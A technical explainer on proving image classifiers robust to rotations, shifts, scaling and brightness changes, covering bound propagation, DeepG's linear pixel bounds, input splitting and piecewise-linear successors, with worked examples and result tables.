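# Verifying neural networks against rotations, lighting changes and other parameterized transformations

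## Why a limit on pixel changes cannot describe a rotation

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. This is one reason aircraft makers such as Airbus and Joby Aviation publish research on verification.

Most work on neural network verification concerns image classifiers, and most of it proves that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Such a limit describes sensor noise reasonably well, but it describes a tilted camera poorly, because a tilt of a few degrees can turn some pixels from black to white while a person still sees the same picture. A set such as "this road sign, rotated by up to 10°" therefore has to be described in a different way.

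### Classifiers, verifiers and bounds

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, written here as numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), computes a score for each class, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A robustness property holds for an image if every image in a chosen set around it receives the same label. Equivalently, and in a form that is easier to calculate with, the correct class's score minus the score of each other class must stay above zero throughout the set.

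A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and as complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Complete verifiers exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so they can take too long to run on large networks. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete, and they run faster but return unknown more often.

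People in the field care more about soundness than completeness. The annual verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers give the example of a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with one input image and a threshold ε. The threshold defines a pixel ball of radius ε, the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

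Bound propagation is the usual way to handle such a ball. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input pixel and computes guaranteed limits for each layer in turn, up to the scores. In the simplest version, each limit is a number. Where a layer takes weighted sums, the verifier applies the weights to the midpoints of the intervals and the absolute values of the weights to the half-widths. Where a layer applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the verifier applies the function to both ends of each interval. The final intervals contain every score the network can produce on the ball, but they are often much too wide. Linear bound propagation narrows them by keeping each limit as a linear function of the input, which preserves the relationship between neurons that depend on the same pixel. The winner of the 2026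 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with a search that divides hard problems into easier ones.

These methods need a simple input set with flat sides, though it does not have to be a ball. The images that a rotation produces do not form such a set.

### From a rotation angle to pixel values

A parameterized transformation changes an image according to a few numbers, called transformation parameters, such as an angle, a shift in pixels or a brightness offset. Software computes the new image backwards, by finding the position in the original that each output pixel's content comes from. If it worked forwards, the original pixels would land between the grid points of the output, and some grid points would receive nothing.

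Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, write out the inverse mappings. With the origin at the centre of the image, u running to the right and v running upwards, the output pixel at (u, v) has this source:

| Transformation | Parameter | Source position in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (u cos φ + v sin φ, v cos φ − u sin φ) |
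| Translation | shifts Δu, Δv | (u − Δu, v − Δv) |
| Scaling | factor 1 + λ, with λ > −1 | (u / (1 + λ), v / (1 + λ)) |
| Shearing | factor γ | (u − γv, v) |

To combine several transformations, one composes the mappings.

The source position rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the software interpolates. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the position. Suppose the position lies a fraction a of the way across and a fraction b of the way up the unit square whose corners are the pixels p₀₀ (lower left), p₁₀ (lower right), p₀₁ (upper left) and p₁₁ (upper right). The interpolated value is

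(1 − a)(1 − b) p₀₀ + a(1 − b) p₁₀ + (1 − a) b p₀₁ + ab p₁₁.

If the source lies outside the original image, the pixel gets a padding value, commonly black. Contrast and brightness are adjusted last. Yang and colleagues replace each interpolated value x with (1 + α)x + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verification method DeepG, gives an example of an MNIST digit rotated by −45°. The digit's pixels have odd-numbered coordinates, so neighbours are two units apart. For the output pixel at (5, 1), the rotation formula gives the source point (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24). The output pixel takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point, at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). The pixel at (3, 5)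 gets about 57% of the weight, the one at (3, 3) gets about 35%, and the other two share the rest. The output value is roughly 0.30.

As the angle varies, the source moves along an arc, and the pixel's value traces a curve as the source passes over light and dark parts of the original. The curve has no jumps, but *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can have kinks where the source crosses from one square of four pixels into the next. Every pixel has its own curve, but the same angle determines all their values. The transformed-image set, which is the set of all images that one original yields over the parameters' range, is therefore a one-dimensional curve that bends through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

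### A one-row image

An image with a single row of four pixels is enough to show the problem with a pixel ball. Let the original be (0, 1, 0, 0), one white pixel on black, and shift it right by t, where t ranges from 0 to 1. The padding is black. The second output pixel has its source at position 2 − t, between the white pixel and the black one before it, so interpolation gives it the value 1 − t. The third has its source at 3 − t and gets the value t. The outer two stay at 0. The transformed-image set therefore consists of the images (0, 1 − t, t, 0), in which the white spot moves smoothly from the second pixel to the third.

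Suppose a very simple network's score is the second pixel plus the third, minus 0.5, and a positive score means the right label. For every shift t, the score is (1 − t) + t − 0.5 = 0.5, so the property holds by a wide margin.

A pixel ball around the original must include the image at t = 1, which is (0, 0, 1, 0). Two of its pixels differ from the original by 1, so the radius must be 1. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius 1 contains every four-pixel image, and the verifier would have to prove that the network gives them all the same label. The same problem arises in larger images wherever a hard edge between black and white moves by a whole pixel. For comparison, Yang and colleagues cite 0.2 and 0.4 as typical radii for MNIST, and 4/255 and 8/255 (the latter about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

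Interval pixel bounds do somewhat better because they give each pixel its own constant lower and upper limit. Here the outer two pixels stay fixed at 0 and only the middle two range from 0 to 1. The lowest score in this box is still 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the score of the all-black image, which no shift by t produces. The box contains that image because separate intervals cannot express the constraint that one middle pixel brightens exactly as the other fades.

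A better verifier would not help either. The box is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set used in place of the true one. A complete verifier determines whether the property holds on the box, and it does not. Completeness with respect to a relaxation is much weaker than completeness with respect to the transformation, and papers on the subject do not always state clearly which one applies.

Suppose instead that the limits may depend on t. The second pixel then has 1 − t as both its lower and upper limit, and the third has t. Adding them cancels t, so the bound on the score is exactly 0.5. These are linear pixel bounds, meaning each pixel's lower and upper limits are linear functions of the transformation parameters. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) notes that interval bounds are the special case in which the slopes are zero.

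The example favors linear bounds because its pixels are linear in t. Under a rotation, pixel values are not linear in the angle, so some gap between the two limits is unavoidable. A limit on pixel changes still fails for the same reason. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when the camera viewpoint changes, a large enough ball may well contain the resulting images, but it loses the constraints that define the transformation.

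### Trying many angles

Even with only one parameter, running the network on many angles cannot replace computing bounds. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, imagine an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. If the network is right at 30° and at the next grid point, 30.00009°, it could still be wrong at some angle in between.

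Testing sampled shifts of the one-row image can miss a failure between them. Let the score be the absolute difference between the second and third pixels, minus 0.1, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Over the shifts, this equals |1 − 2t| − 0.1. The score is positive at the four evenly spaced shifts 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but it is −0.1 at t = 1/2. With 0.001 in place of 0.1, an even grid of a hundred shifts also misses the failure. Samples can be part of a proof only when there is a limit on how much the score can change between them, such as one from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes.

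Yet one of the earliest verifiers for rotations gave real guarantees by trying individual angles. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this tool, VeriVis, which relies on the fact that digital images are discrete. Its version of rotation rounds each rotated coordinate to the nearest whole number instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, a pixel moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The output image stays the same until some pixel crosses such a line, so testing one angle between each crossing and the next covers every angle in that interval.

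The number of stretches is finite and manageable. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2° either way, Pei and colleagues had to check at most 95,496 angles. Brightness required fewer checks, because when pixel values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, only 511 offsets can matter. VeriVis only runs the network on each image, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Pei and colleagues used it on fifteen vision systems, five of them commercial services. On average, it verified the tested properties for about 31.7% of the test images, and it found concrete failures for many others.

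Enumeration depends on the rounding. With rounding, the one-row image has just two shifted versions, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so checking both is enough. Bilinear interpolation yields a different image for each of the uncountably many values of t, which makes brute-force enumeration impossible, as Balunović and colleagues remark. Enumeration still works when the parameters are naturally discrete. Mohapatra and colleagues used it for shifts by whole pixels, which took under 1.4 seconds on average for each network they tried. Even then, the number of cases multiplies when several transformations are combined.

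### Cutting the range into pieces

In input splitting, the verifier cuts the parameter range into pieces, such as [0°, 1°] and [1°, 2°], and certifies each piece with bounds that hold for every angle inside it. Neighbouring pieces share an endpoint, so this method covers the angles that a grid would leave unchecked between its points. If every piece passes, the property holds for the whole range.

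Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, and even interval pixel bounds can then be enough to prove the property. The first score on the one-row image was the sum of the middle pixels minus 0.5. Over a piece of width w, each middle pixel varies by only w, so the interval bound on the score is at least 0.5 − w. With two pieces the bound is exactly zero, which is not enough. With three pieces it rises to 1/6, which proves the property.

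On real networks, the gain from splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces can be large. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way. Using 1° pieces instead of 6° pieces raised the certified rate from 86% to 98% of the first 100 test images, which included every image the network classified correctly without rotation. The time per image rose from about 48 seconds to about 211 seconds.

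How many pieces a range needs depends on the quality of the bounds and on the images. Yang and colleagues, who use interval pixel bounds, cut the same 60° range for MNIST into pieces of a quarter of a degree, which makes 240. Even in a piece that narrow, the widest pixel intervals were about 0.12. For rotations of up to 5° on Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, their pieces were a thousandth of a degree wide, or 10,000 for the range. Mohapatra and colleagues report that simple splitting gave good results for rotation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only at around 40,000 pieces, more than they could afford. (They also identify a limit on how large a piece can be: blends of differently rotated images may belong to another class.)

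The verifier runs once on each piece of the parameter space, and cutting each of d parameter ranges into K intervals produces K^d boxes. For shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, Yang and colleagues used boxes of 0.05 by 0.05 pixels, which required 80 × 80 = 6,400 runs for one image. When they combined shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness, they kept the ranges narrow, with rotation limited to 2° either way, and did not cut the contrast and brightness ranges. That still left 16 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 boxes. Cutting all five ranges into 64 intervals each would have produced more than a billion.

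A verifier can either make each run extremely fast or find bounds tight enough that the pieces can stay large. Cohen and colleagues sort the existing tools roughly this way. The fast tools rely heavily on splitting, while DeepG, which encloses each pixel's curve between two linear bounds, is slow on every piece and can process comparatively few.

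## DeepG: linear bounds on every pixel by sampling and correction

DeepG came from a research group at ETH Zurich that had already used interval bounds on pixels to prove a network robust to rotation. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bound propagation, and tried it on a rotated digit. This was the first robustness proof for a rotation that interpolates between pixels. It took about eight minutes for one image on a small network, and the reasons it was so slow explain much of DeepG's design.

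### Bounding one operation at a time

Singh and colleagues took the chain of operations that computes a rotated pixel and ran it on intervals instead of numbers. A range of angles gives an interval for the cosine and another for the sine, these give intervals for the source coordinates and then for the interpolation weights, and the last step yields a lower and an upper limit for the pixel. (Their weights depend on each neighbour's distance from the source, which differs slightly from bilinear interpolation.)

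Most operations in the chain add some slack, because an interval does not record which angle produced each value in it. In the rotated digit discussed earlier, as the angle runs from 0° to −45°, the source for the output pixel at (5, 1) moves along an arc from (5, 1) to about (2.83, 4.24). The arc passes through three of the squares formed by neighbouring pixels. Interval arithmetic allows any horizontal coordinate from 2.83 to 5 together with any vertical coordinate from 0.71 to 4.54. That rectangle overlaps six squares and includes points far from the arc. Interpolation adds more slack, because the four weights sum to 1 for any actual source position, but four separate intervals do not enforce this. Singh and colleagues remove some of this slack by using the fact that a weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages.

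They made up for the rest by splitting the range of angles at two levels. They tested this on one image of the digit 3 and a network with 610 hidden neurons. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45° to 65°. They cut this range into 220 pieces of half a degree and cut each piece into 300 slivers. After computing interval bounds for all 66,000 slivers, they took the smallest box around the 300 results in each piece and ran DeepPoly on the 220 boxes. The interval arithmetic took two and a half minutes and DeepPoly took another five and a half.

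Two of their failed attempts show two separate problems. With 220 pieces but no slivers, the proof failed because interval arithmetic was too loose on some pixels, even over half a degree. With 10,000 slivers but only one box for the whole range, the box fitted the rotated images closely, but the proof still failed, for the same reason as with the box around the one-row image.

DeepG addresses both problems. It treats the whole chain from parameters to pixel value as one function, so no slack builds up between operations. It then bounds that function with sloped lines instead of constants.

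### The objective

Let g(κ) be the value of one output pixel as a function of the transformation parameters κ, which may include contrast and brightness as well as an angle or a shift. DeepG cuts the parameter range into pieces and handles each piece and each pixel separately. On a piece h, it looks for a slope w and an offset b such that

w·κ + b ≤ g(κ) for every κ in h,

and among all such lines it wants the one with the smallest average gap

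L(w, b) = average over h of [g(κ) − (w·κ + b)].

With one parameter, this average is the area between the curve and the line, divided by the width of the piece. DeepG finds the upper bound the same way, but with the line above the curve instead of below it. With several parameters, the lines become planes or hyperplanes, and the method is otherwise the same.

The inequality is hard to guarantee because it must hold at infinitely many values of κ, and g is neither linear nor convex. Balunović and colleagues therefore first solve an easier problem, whose solution may violate the inequality, and then correct that solution by an amount that provably makes the inequality hold.

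### Step one: a line that fits the samples

DeepG samples parameter values at random from the piece and computes the pixel's value at each. It then finds the line that is closest on average to the sampled values, among lines that lie on or below all of them. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly.

The paper's example is the pixel at (5, 1), with the angle φ ranging from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). This table shows the values at five random angles, for which the linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ.

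| Angle φ | Pixel value | Line 1.07 − 0.90φ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The average gap equals the average pixel value, 0.82, minus the line's height at the average angle, φ = 0.38. The average gap is therefore smallest when the line is as high as possible at that angle without passing above any sample. This line touches the first and last samples, which prevent it from going higher.

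The line is not yet a valid bound. At φ = 0 its height is 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1, so it is at least 0.07 above the curve there. None of the five samples was close enough to zero to reveal this.

### Step two: how far the line can be wrong

The violation at a given φ is the line's height minus the pixel's true value, here 1.07 − 0.90φ − g(φ). DeepG computes a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum violation over the whole piece using branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the piece and concentrates on the parts that could still contain the maximum.

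For any box of parameters, the violation f satisfies

f(κ) ≤ f(centre) + ½ Σᵢ Gᵢ · (width of the box in parameter i),

where Gᵢ is a limit on how steeply f can change in parameter i anywhere in the box. The value at the centre comes from running the transformation once. The sum accounts for the farthest that any point in the box can lie from the centre.

The search keeps a list of boxes ordered by these upper limits. It repeatedly splits the box with the highest limit and computes limits for the smaller boxes. It stops when no limit exceeds the largest violation found at any centre by more than a tolerance ε. Cohen and colleagues identify the procedure as a version of DOO, a known optimisation algorithm, and point out that the limits remain valid throughout, so stopping early would give a looser but still valid bound.

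In the example, with ε = 0.02, the search returns 0.08. The true maximum violation then lies between 0.08 and 0.10.

### Step three: shifting the line

DeepG lowers the line by the violation plus the tolerance, 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and keeps the slope. The corrected line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies on or below the pixel's curve at every angle from 0 to π/4. DeepG corrects the upper bound the same way, but raises the line instead of lowering it.

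The random samples therefore affect only how tight the bound is. Unlucky samples give a poor line that needs a large shift, but the shifted line is still sound. The certificate is deterministic even though computing it involves random sampling.

DeepG then passes its pixel bounds to DeepPoly, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound, each linear in earlier neurons. For a ReLU whose input x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper bound is the line u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is either 0 or x, whichever leaves less area between the two bounds. To bound a score, DeepPoly substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers. With DeepG's pixel bounds, the substitution can continue past the pixels to the transformation parameters, so the effects of pixels that brighten and fade together can cancel, as they did in the one-row image.

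### Where the gradient limits come from

The search in step two depends on the numbers Gᵢ, which DeepG computes with interval arithmetic. It uses reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients when training a neural network, which works backwards through a chain of operations and multiplies their local derivatives. DeepG replaces each local derivative with the range of values it can take over the box.

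For a rotated pixel, the derivative depends on how fast the source position moves as the angle changes and how steeply the interpolated image changes at that position. The source of the pixel at (5, 1) is √26 ≈ 5.1 units from the centre, so it moves 5.1 units per radian. Neighbouring pixels are two units apart and differ by at most 1, so the image's slope is at most ½ in each direction. Together these give a rough limit of about 3.6 per radian on the pixel's rate of change. The line's slope of 0.9 raises the limit on the violation's rate of change to about 4.5.

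Applied to the whole piece, this limit would let the violation exceed its value at the centre by 4.5 × 0.39 ≈ 1.8, which is useless for numbers between 0 and 1. Cutting the piece into about 90 equal parts reduces this excess to 0.02. Branch and bound can need far fewer parts, because it stops splitting a part once the limit there is low enough, and because the interval derivatives reflect the actual pixel values near the arc. For example, the image's slope is zero where the source passes over plain background.

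Interval arithmetic loosens DeepG's bounds less than it loosened Singh and colleagues' pixel bounds. The allowance is a gradient limit multiplied by a width, so it shrinks towards zero as the search splits boxes into smaller ones, even if the gradient limit is loose. Loose intervals make DeepG slower, but the tolerance ε still controls how far the final bound can be from the best shift of the line.

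Balunović and colleagues use the derivative intervals in two more ways. If an interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the violation only rises or only falls across the box as that parameter increases. Its maximum is then on one face of the box, so the search can fix the parameter at its value there. When the search cuts a box, it splits the side with the largest product of length and gradient limit, which is not always the longest side.

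### What the optimality theorem promises

The paper proves that DeepG's bounds are asymptotically optimal. Write (w*, b*) for the sound line with the smallest possible average gap. For every δ > 0 there is a number of samples beyond which, with high probability,

|L(w, b) − L(w*, b*)| < δ + ε.

With enough samples and a small enough tolerance, DeepG's line is almost as good as the best one. Only this closeness is probabilistic, and the line is a sound bound with any number of samples. The theorem does not give the number of samples needed for a particular δ.

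The bounds are also optimal only for each pixel separately. Suppose two pixels have the values t² and 1 − t² for t between 0 and 1, so their sum is always 1. The best linear bounds are t − ¼ and t for the first pixel, and 1 − t and 5/4 − t for the second. Adding the lower bounds gives ¾ and adding the upper bounds gives 5/4, so the relaxation allows any sum in between. A network whose score is the sum minus 0.8 is right for every t because its score is always 0.2, but the lowest score on the relaxation is −0.05. No verifier could prove the property from these bounds, even though each is the best possible for its pixel.

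Pixel curves bend like this because bilinear interpolation multiplies two coordinates together. Two remedies are to split the range, which makes the curves straighter within each piece, and to use bounds with more than one segment, as Batten and colleagues later did.

### The experiments of 2019

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and dropped those that the network misclassified before any transformation, so the certified rates below are shares of correctly classified images. The networks were small, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. The researchers included randomly transformed copies in the training images and also trained the networks to resist harmful small pixel changes found with a search method called PGD.

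For comparison, they extended Singh and colleagues' interval method to the other transformations. Both methods worked on the same pieces, used DeepPoly as the verifier and took about the same time to run. A simple attack tried 100 random transformations of each image, which gave a lower limit on how many images the network gets wrong somewhere in the range.

| Dataset | Transformation | Attack succeeded (%) | Certified, intervals (%) | Certified, DeepG (%) |
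|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST | translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| MNIST | shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaling ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
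| Fashion-MNIST | scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

The interval method certified some images for single-parameter transformations but almost none once there were two or more parameters. DeepG also certified fewer images as parameters were added, though the attack column shows that the networks' vulnerability to attack was not the main reason. For CIFAR-10 rotation, certificates and successful attacks together account for 98.6% of the images. For the MNIST combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness, no attack succeeded and DeepG certified only 34% of the images, so it remained unknown whether the network was robust on the other two thirds.

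Cohen and colleagues reran the program and reproduced the rotation results. With 6° pieces, they certified 86 MNIST images, or 87.8% of the correctly classified ones, which matches the table. For CIFAR-10 they certified 65 of 74, which also matches.

Much of DeepG's advantage comes from bounding the whole chain of operations at once, not just from using sloped bounds. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that computes linear bounds one operation at a time. General polyhedra, which allow any number of linear constraints between pixels, would have been too slow, because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables and every pixel adds one. They instead wrote rules for addition and multiplication in DeepPoly's restricted form, which has one lower and one upper bound per quantity. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, this version certified 14%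 of images, compared with 90% for DeepG. It certified 23% against DeepG's 75% for scaling by up to 4%, and 12% against 38% for shearing by up to 10%. Intervals certified no images in any of the three tests.

The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many samples, but DeepG needed few in a test on rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, it certified 54.8% of images. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 with the same number of samples raised the rate to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the rate was 98.2% and the time 46.1 seconds.

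### The effect of training

The training method affected the results as much as the choice of bounds did. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture in six ways and tried to certify translations of up to two pixels in each direction. Two of the six used DiffAI, which propagates bounds through the network during training. Later work on certified training extended this idea to geometric transformations.

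| Training | Accuracy (%) | Attack succeeded (%) | Certified, intervals (%) | Certified, DeepG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Translated copies | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| PGD | 98.9 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| PGD and translated copies | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| DiffAI and translated copies | 98.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

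Training on translated copies of the images removed most of the real errors, cutting the attack's success rate from 52% to 4%, but more than half of the images still could not be certified. Adding PGD training barely changed the attack's success rate but raised the certified rate by 30 percentage points. PGD training makes a network more tolerant of pixel noise, and the gap between each pixel's lower and upper linear bounds introduces something similar to noise during verification.

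### Larger networks and running time

The largest networks in the paper were two residual networks for CIFAR-10, in which some connections skip layers. Balunović and colleagues limited the rotation to 2° in either direction. On ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons and an accuracy of 83.8%, the verifier certified 91.1% of the images with DeepG's bounds and 1.3% with interval bounds. The verifier took 528 seconds per image on average.

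Verifying ResNet-18, which has 558,000 neurons, took 1,652 seconds per image. DeepG certified 82.2% and intervals 77.8%. This was the only network on which intervals came close to DeepG, but it was trained with DiffAI and its accuracy was only 40.2%. If the certification rates apply to correctly classified images, as in the other experiments, and the test images were typical, about 33% of all images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with about 76% for ResNet-Tiny.

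A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Balunović and colleagues worried about how long it would take to solve a linear program for every pixel and every piece and then run branch and bound. The reviewer suggested accepting a looser shift and using the time saved to divide the parameter range more finely, but later accepted the authors' reply that the verifier and the bound computation have very different running times. The results on residual networks support that reply. Computing the bounds took 25 seconds on average, a small fraction of the verifier's time, so it made sense to spend more time tightening the bounds and call the verifier less often.

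DeepG was still slow to certify small networks when the range was split into many pieces. Cohen and colleagues, using slower hardware than the original DeepG experiments, measured about 2,390 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for rotations of up to 10° split into 1° pieces. Their reformulation for graphics processors was up to 526 times faster than DeepG in their tests.

### Proving that a network is always wrong

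A verifier can use the same bounds to prove that a network fails throughout a range, by showing that the same wrong class always scores above all the others. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, used DeepG to find boxes of parameters, such as a range of angles combined with a range of scales, in which the network misclassifies every image.

The program PARADE first runs an attack to collect misclassified transformations of an image, then fits a box around their parameters. The box usually also contains the parameters of some correctly classified images, so the first attempt at a proof fails. That attempt still produces a lower bound, linear in the parameters, on the wrong class's lead over the other classes. PARADE uses this bound to choose which sides of the box to move inwards, keeping the box as large as it can, and tries again until the proof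 succeeds.

Dimitrov and colleagues ran PARADE on three networks, with three combinations of transformations per network and three or four parameters per combination. Across the nine tests, PARADE found a proven region for 356 of 392 pairs of an image and a wrong class. A baseline that only split the initial box into more pieces found one for 33 pairs in similar running time. PARADE took between 6 and 25 minutes per region on average. The paper reports that the typical region contains more than 10⁶⁴ misclassified images, and in one test more than 10⁵⁹⁹. Those counts are based on DeepG's pixel bounds, so they include images that no parameter setting produces.

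Unlike a proof, sampling can accept a region as adversarial even when most samples from part of it don't fool the network. An earlier method accepts a region if at least 90% of random samples from it fool the network. On one of the nine tests, it found 24 such regions, where an average of 95.5% of samples fooled the network. Dimitrov and colleagues then examined a small box in the corner of each region nearest the original image, a tenth as wide as the region in every parameter. In 14 of the 24 boxes, fewer than half of the samples fooled the network, and in 9 of those, none did.

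## Piecewise-linear bounds and Super-DeepG: tighter and faster successors

DeepG bounds each pixel's value with one line below and one above, which fit loosely when the value curves as the transformation parameter changes. Batten and colleagues bounded the curve with more lines. Super-DeepG, released by Cohen and colleagues in April 2026, keeps single lines but computes them so quickly that it is practical to split the parameter range into many small pieces.

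### Several lines per pixel

The piecewise-linear bounds of Batten and colleagues have the form

max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) ≤ g(κ) ≤ min over j of (vⱼ·κ + cⱼ),

where g(κ) is again the pixel's value at parameters κ. Each line on the left is a lower bound in its own right, so the highest of them at any κ is also a lower bound.

If the earlier one-row image (0, 1, 0, 0) shifts right by t pixels, with t now ranging from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the third pixel's value rises from 0 to 1 at t = 1 and then falls back to 0. A single linear upper bound must be at least 1 at t = 1, the midpoint of the range, so its average is also at least 1, twice the pixel's average value. The smaller of the two lines t and 2 − t matches the pixel's value exactly.

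Extra lines do not improve the lower bound on the tent. A lower line must be at or below 0 at both ends, so it is also at or below 0 in between, and the relaxation still allows a black pixel at t = 1, when the pixel is actually white. In general, the lower bound is a maximum of lines, which can only bend upwards, and the upper bound is a minimum of lines, which can only bend downwards. As the number of lines grows, the bounds approach the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it.

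A second line helps most when the curve has one sharp peak or dip. If the curve has many peaks or dips, the two lines end up with similar slopes and do little better than one. Batten and colleagues measured the area between the bounds and found that the advantage over single lines kept growing for rotations up to 15°. For scaling, the advantage peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then shrank.

Fitting all the lines together is hard because where each line is the highest depends on the other lines. Batten and colleagues therefore divide the range into subdomains first and solve one linear program for each. Each program minimises the average gap over the samples in its subdomain, but the line must stay below the samples from the whole range. Without that condition, a line that fits the left half well could rise above the curve in the right half, and the maximum of the lines would no longer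 be a lower bound.

The quality of the result depends on where the range is divided, but finding the best division for the samples is impractical. The experiments use two lines per bound and a rule of thumb: fit a single upper line and a single lower line first, then divide each bound at the sample where the curve is farthest from the opposite line. For the tent's upper bound, that sample is the peak. The lines then need the same correction as DeepG's.

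In these experiments, only one side of each pixel's curve, upper or lower, gets a second line. Durand and colleagues later used two lines on both sides. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this and their other changes to the algorithm reduced the area between the bounds by about 1% or less for 5° rotations and by 6% to 7% for 20° rotations.

### Why these bounds need a solver

DeepPoly's backward substitution needs a single line for each bound. If a bound were the maximum of two lines, the method would have to use one and lose the benefit of the other.

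This difficulty does not arise with a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each extra line adds one constraint, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU is switched on. Batten and colleagues use VENUS, a verifier of this kind that is complete with respect to the relaxation. They argue that with such a slow verifier, one call on the whole range with better bounds takes much less time than a separate call on every piece.

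They tested this on 50 random MNIST test images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image and no input splitting. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, and the other networks have two and six fully connected layers. Percentages are of all 50 images.

| Network | Transformation | Certified, single lines (%) | Certified, piecewise (%) | "Falsified", single lines (%) | "Falsified", piecewise (%) |
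|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | rotation, 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional | shearing, 0.2 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional | scaling, 1.3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional | translation, 0.15 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-layer | rotation, 5° | 26 | 28 | 74 | 72 |
| Two-layer | shearing, 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Six-layer | rotation, 15° | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Six-layer | shearing, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 |

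The convolutional network gained most. The average time for its rotation test also fell, from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the solver reached a decision sooner on the tighter set. On the two-layer network, the ranges were so small that the pixel curves were nearly straight, so the second line mostly added running time. For scaling, it raised the average time from 1.1 to 51 seconds without certifying any more images.

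### Counterexamples that are not transformed images

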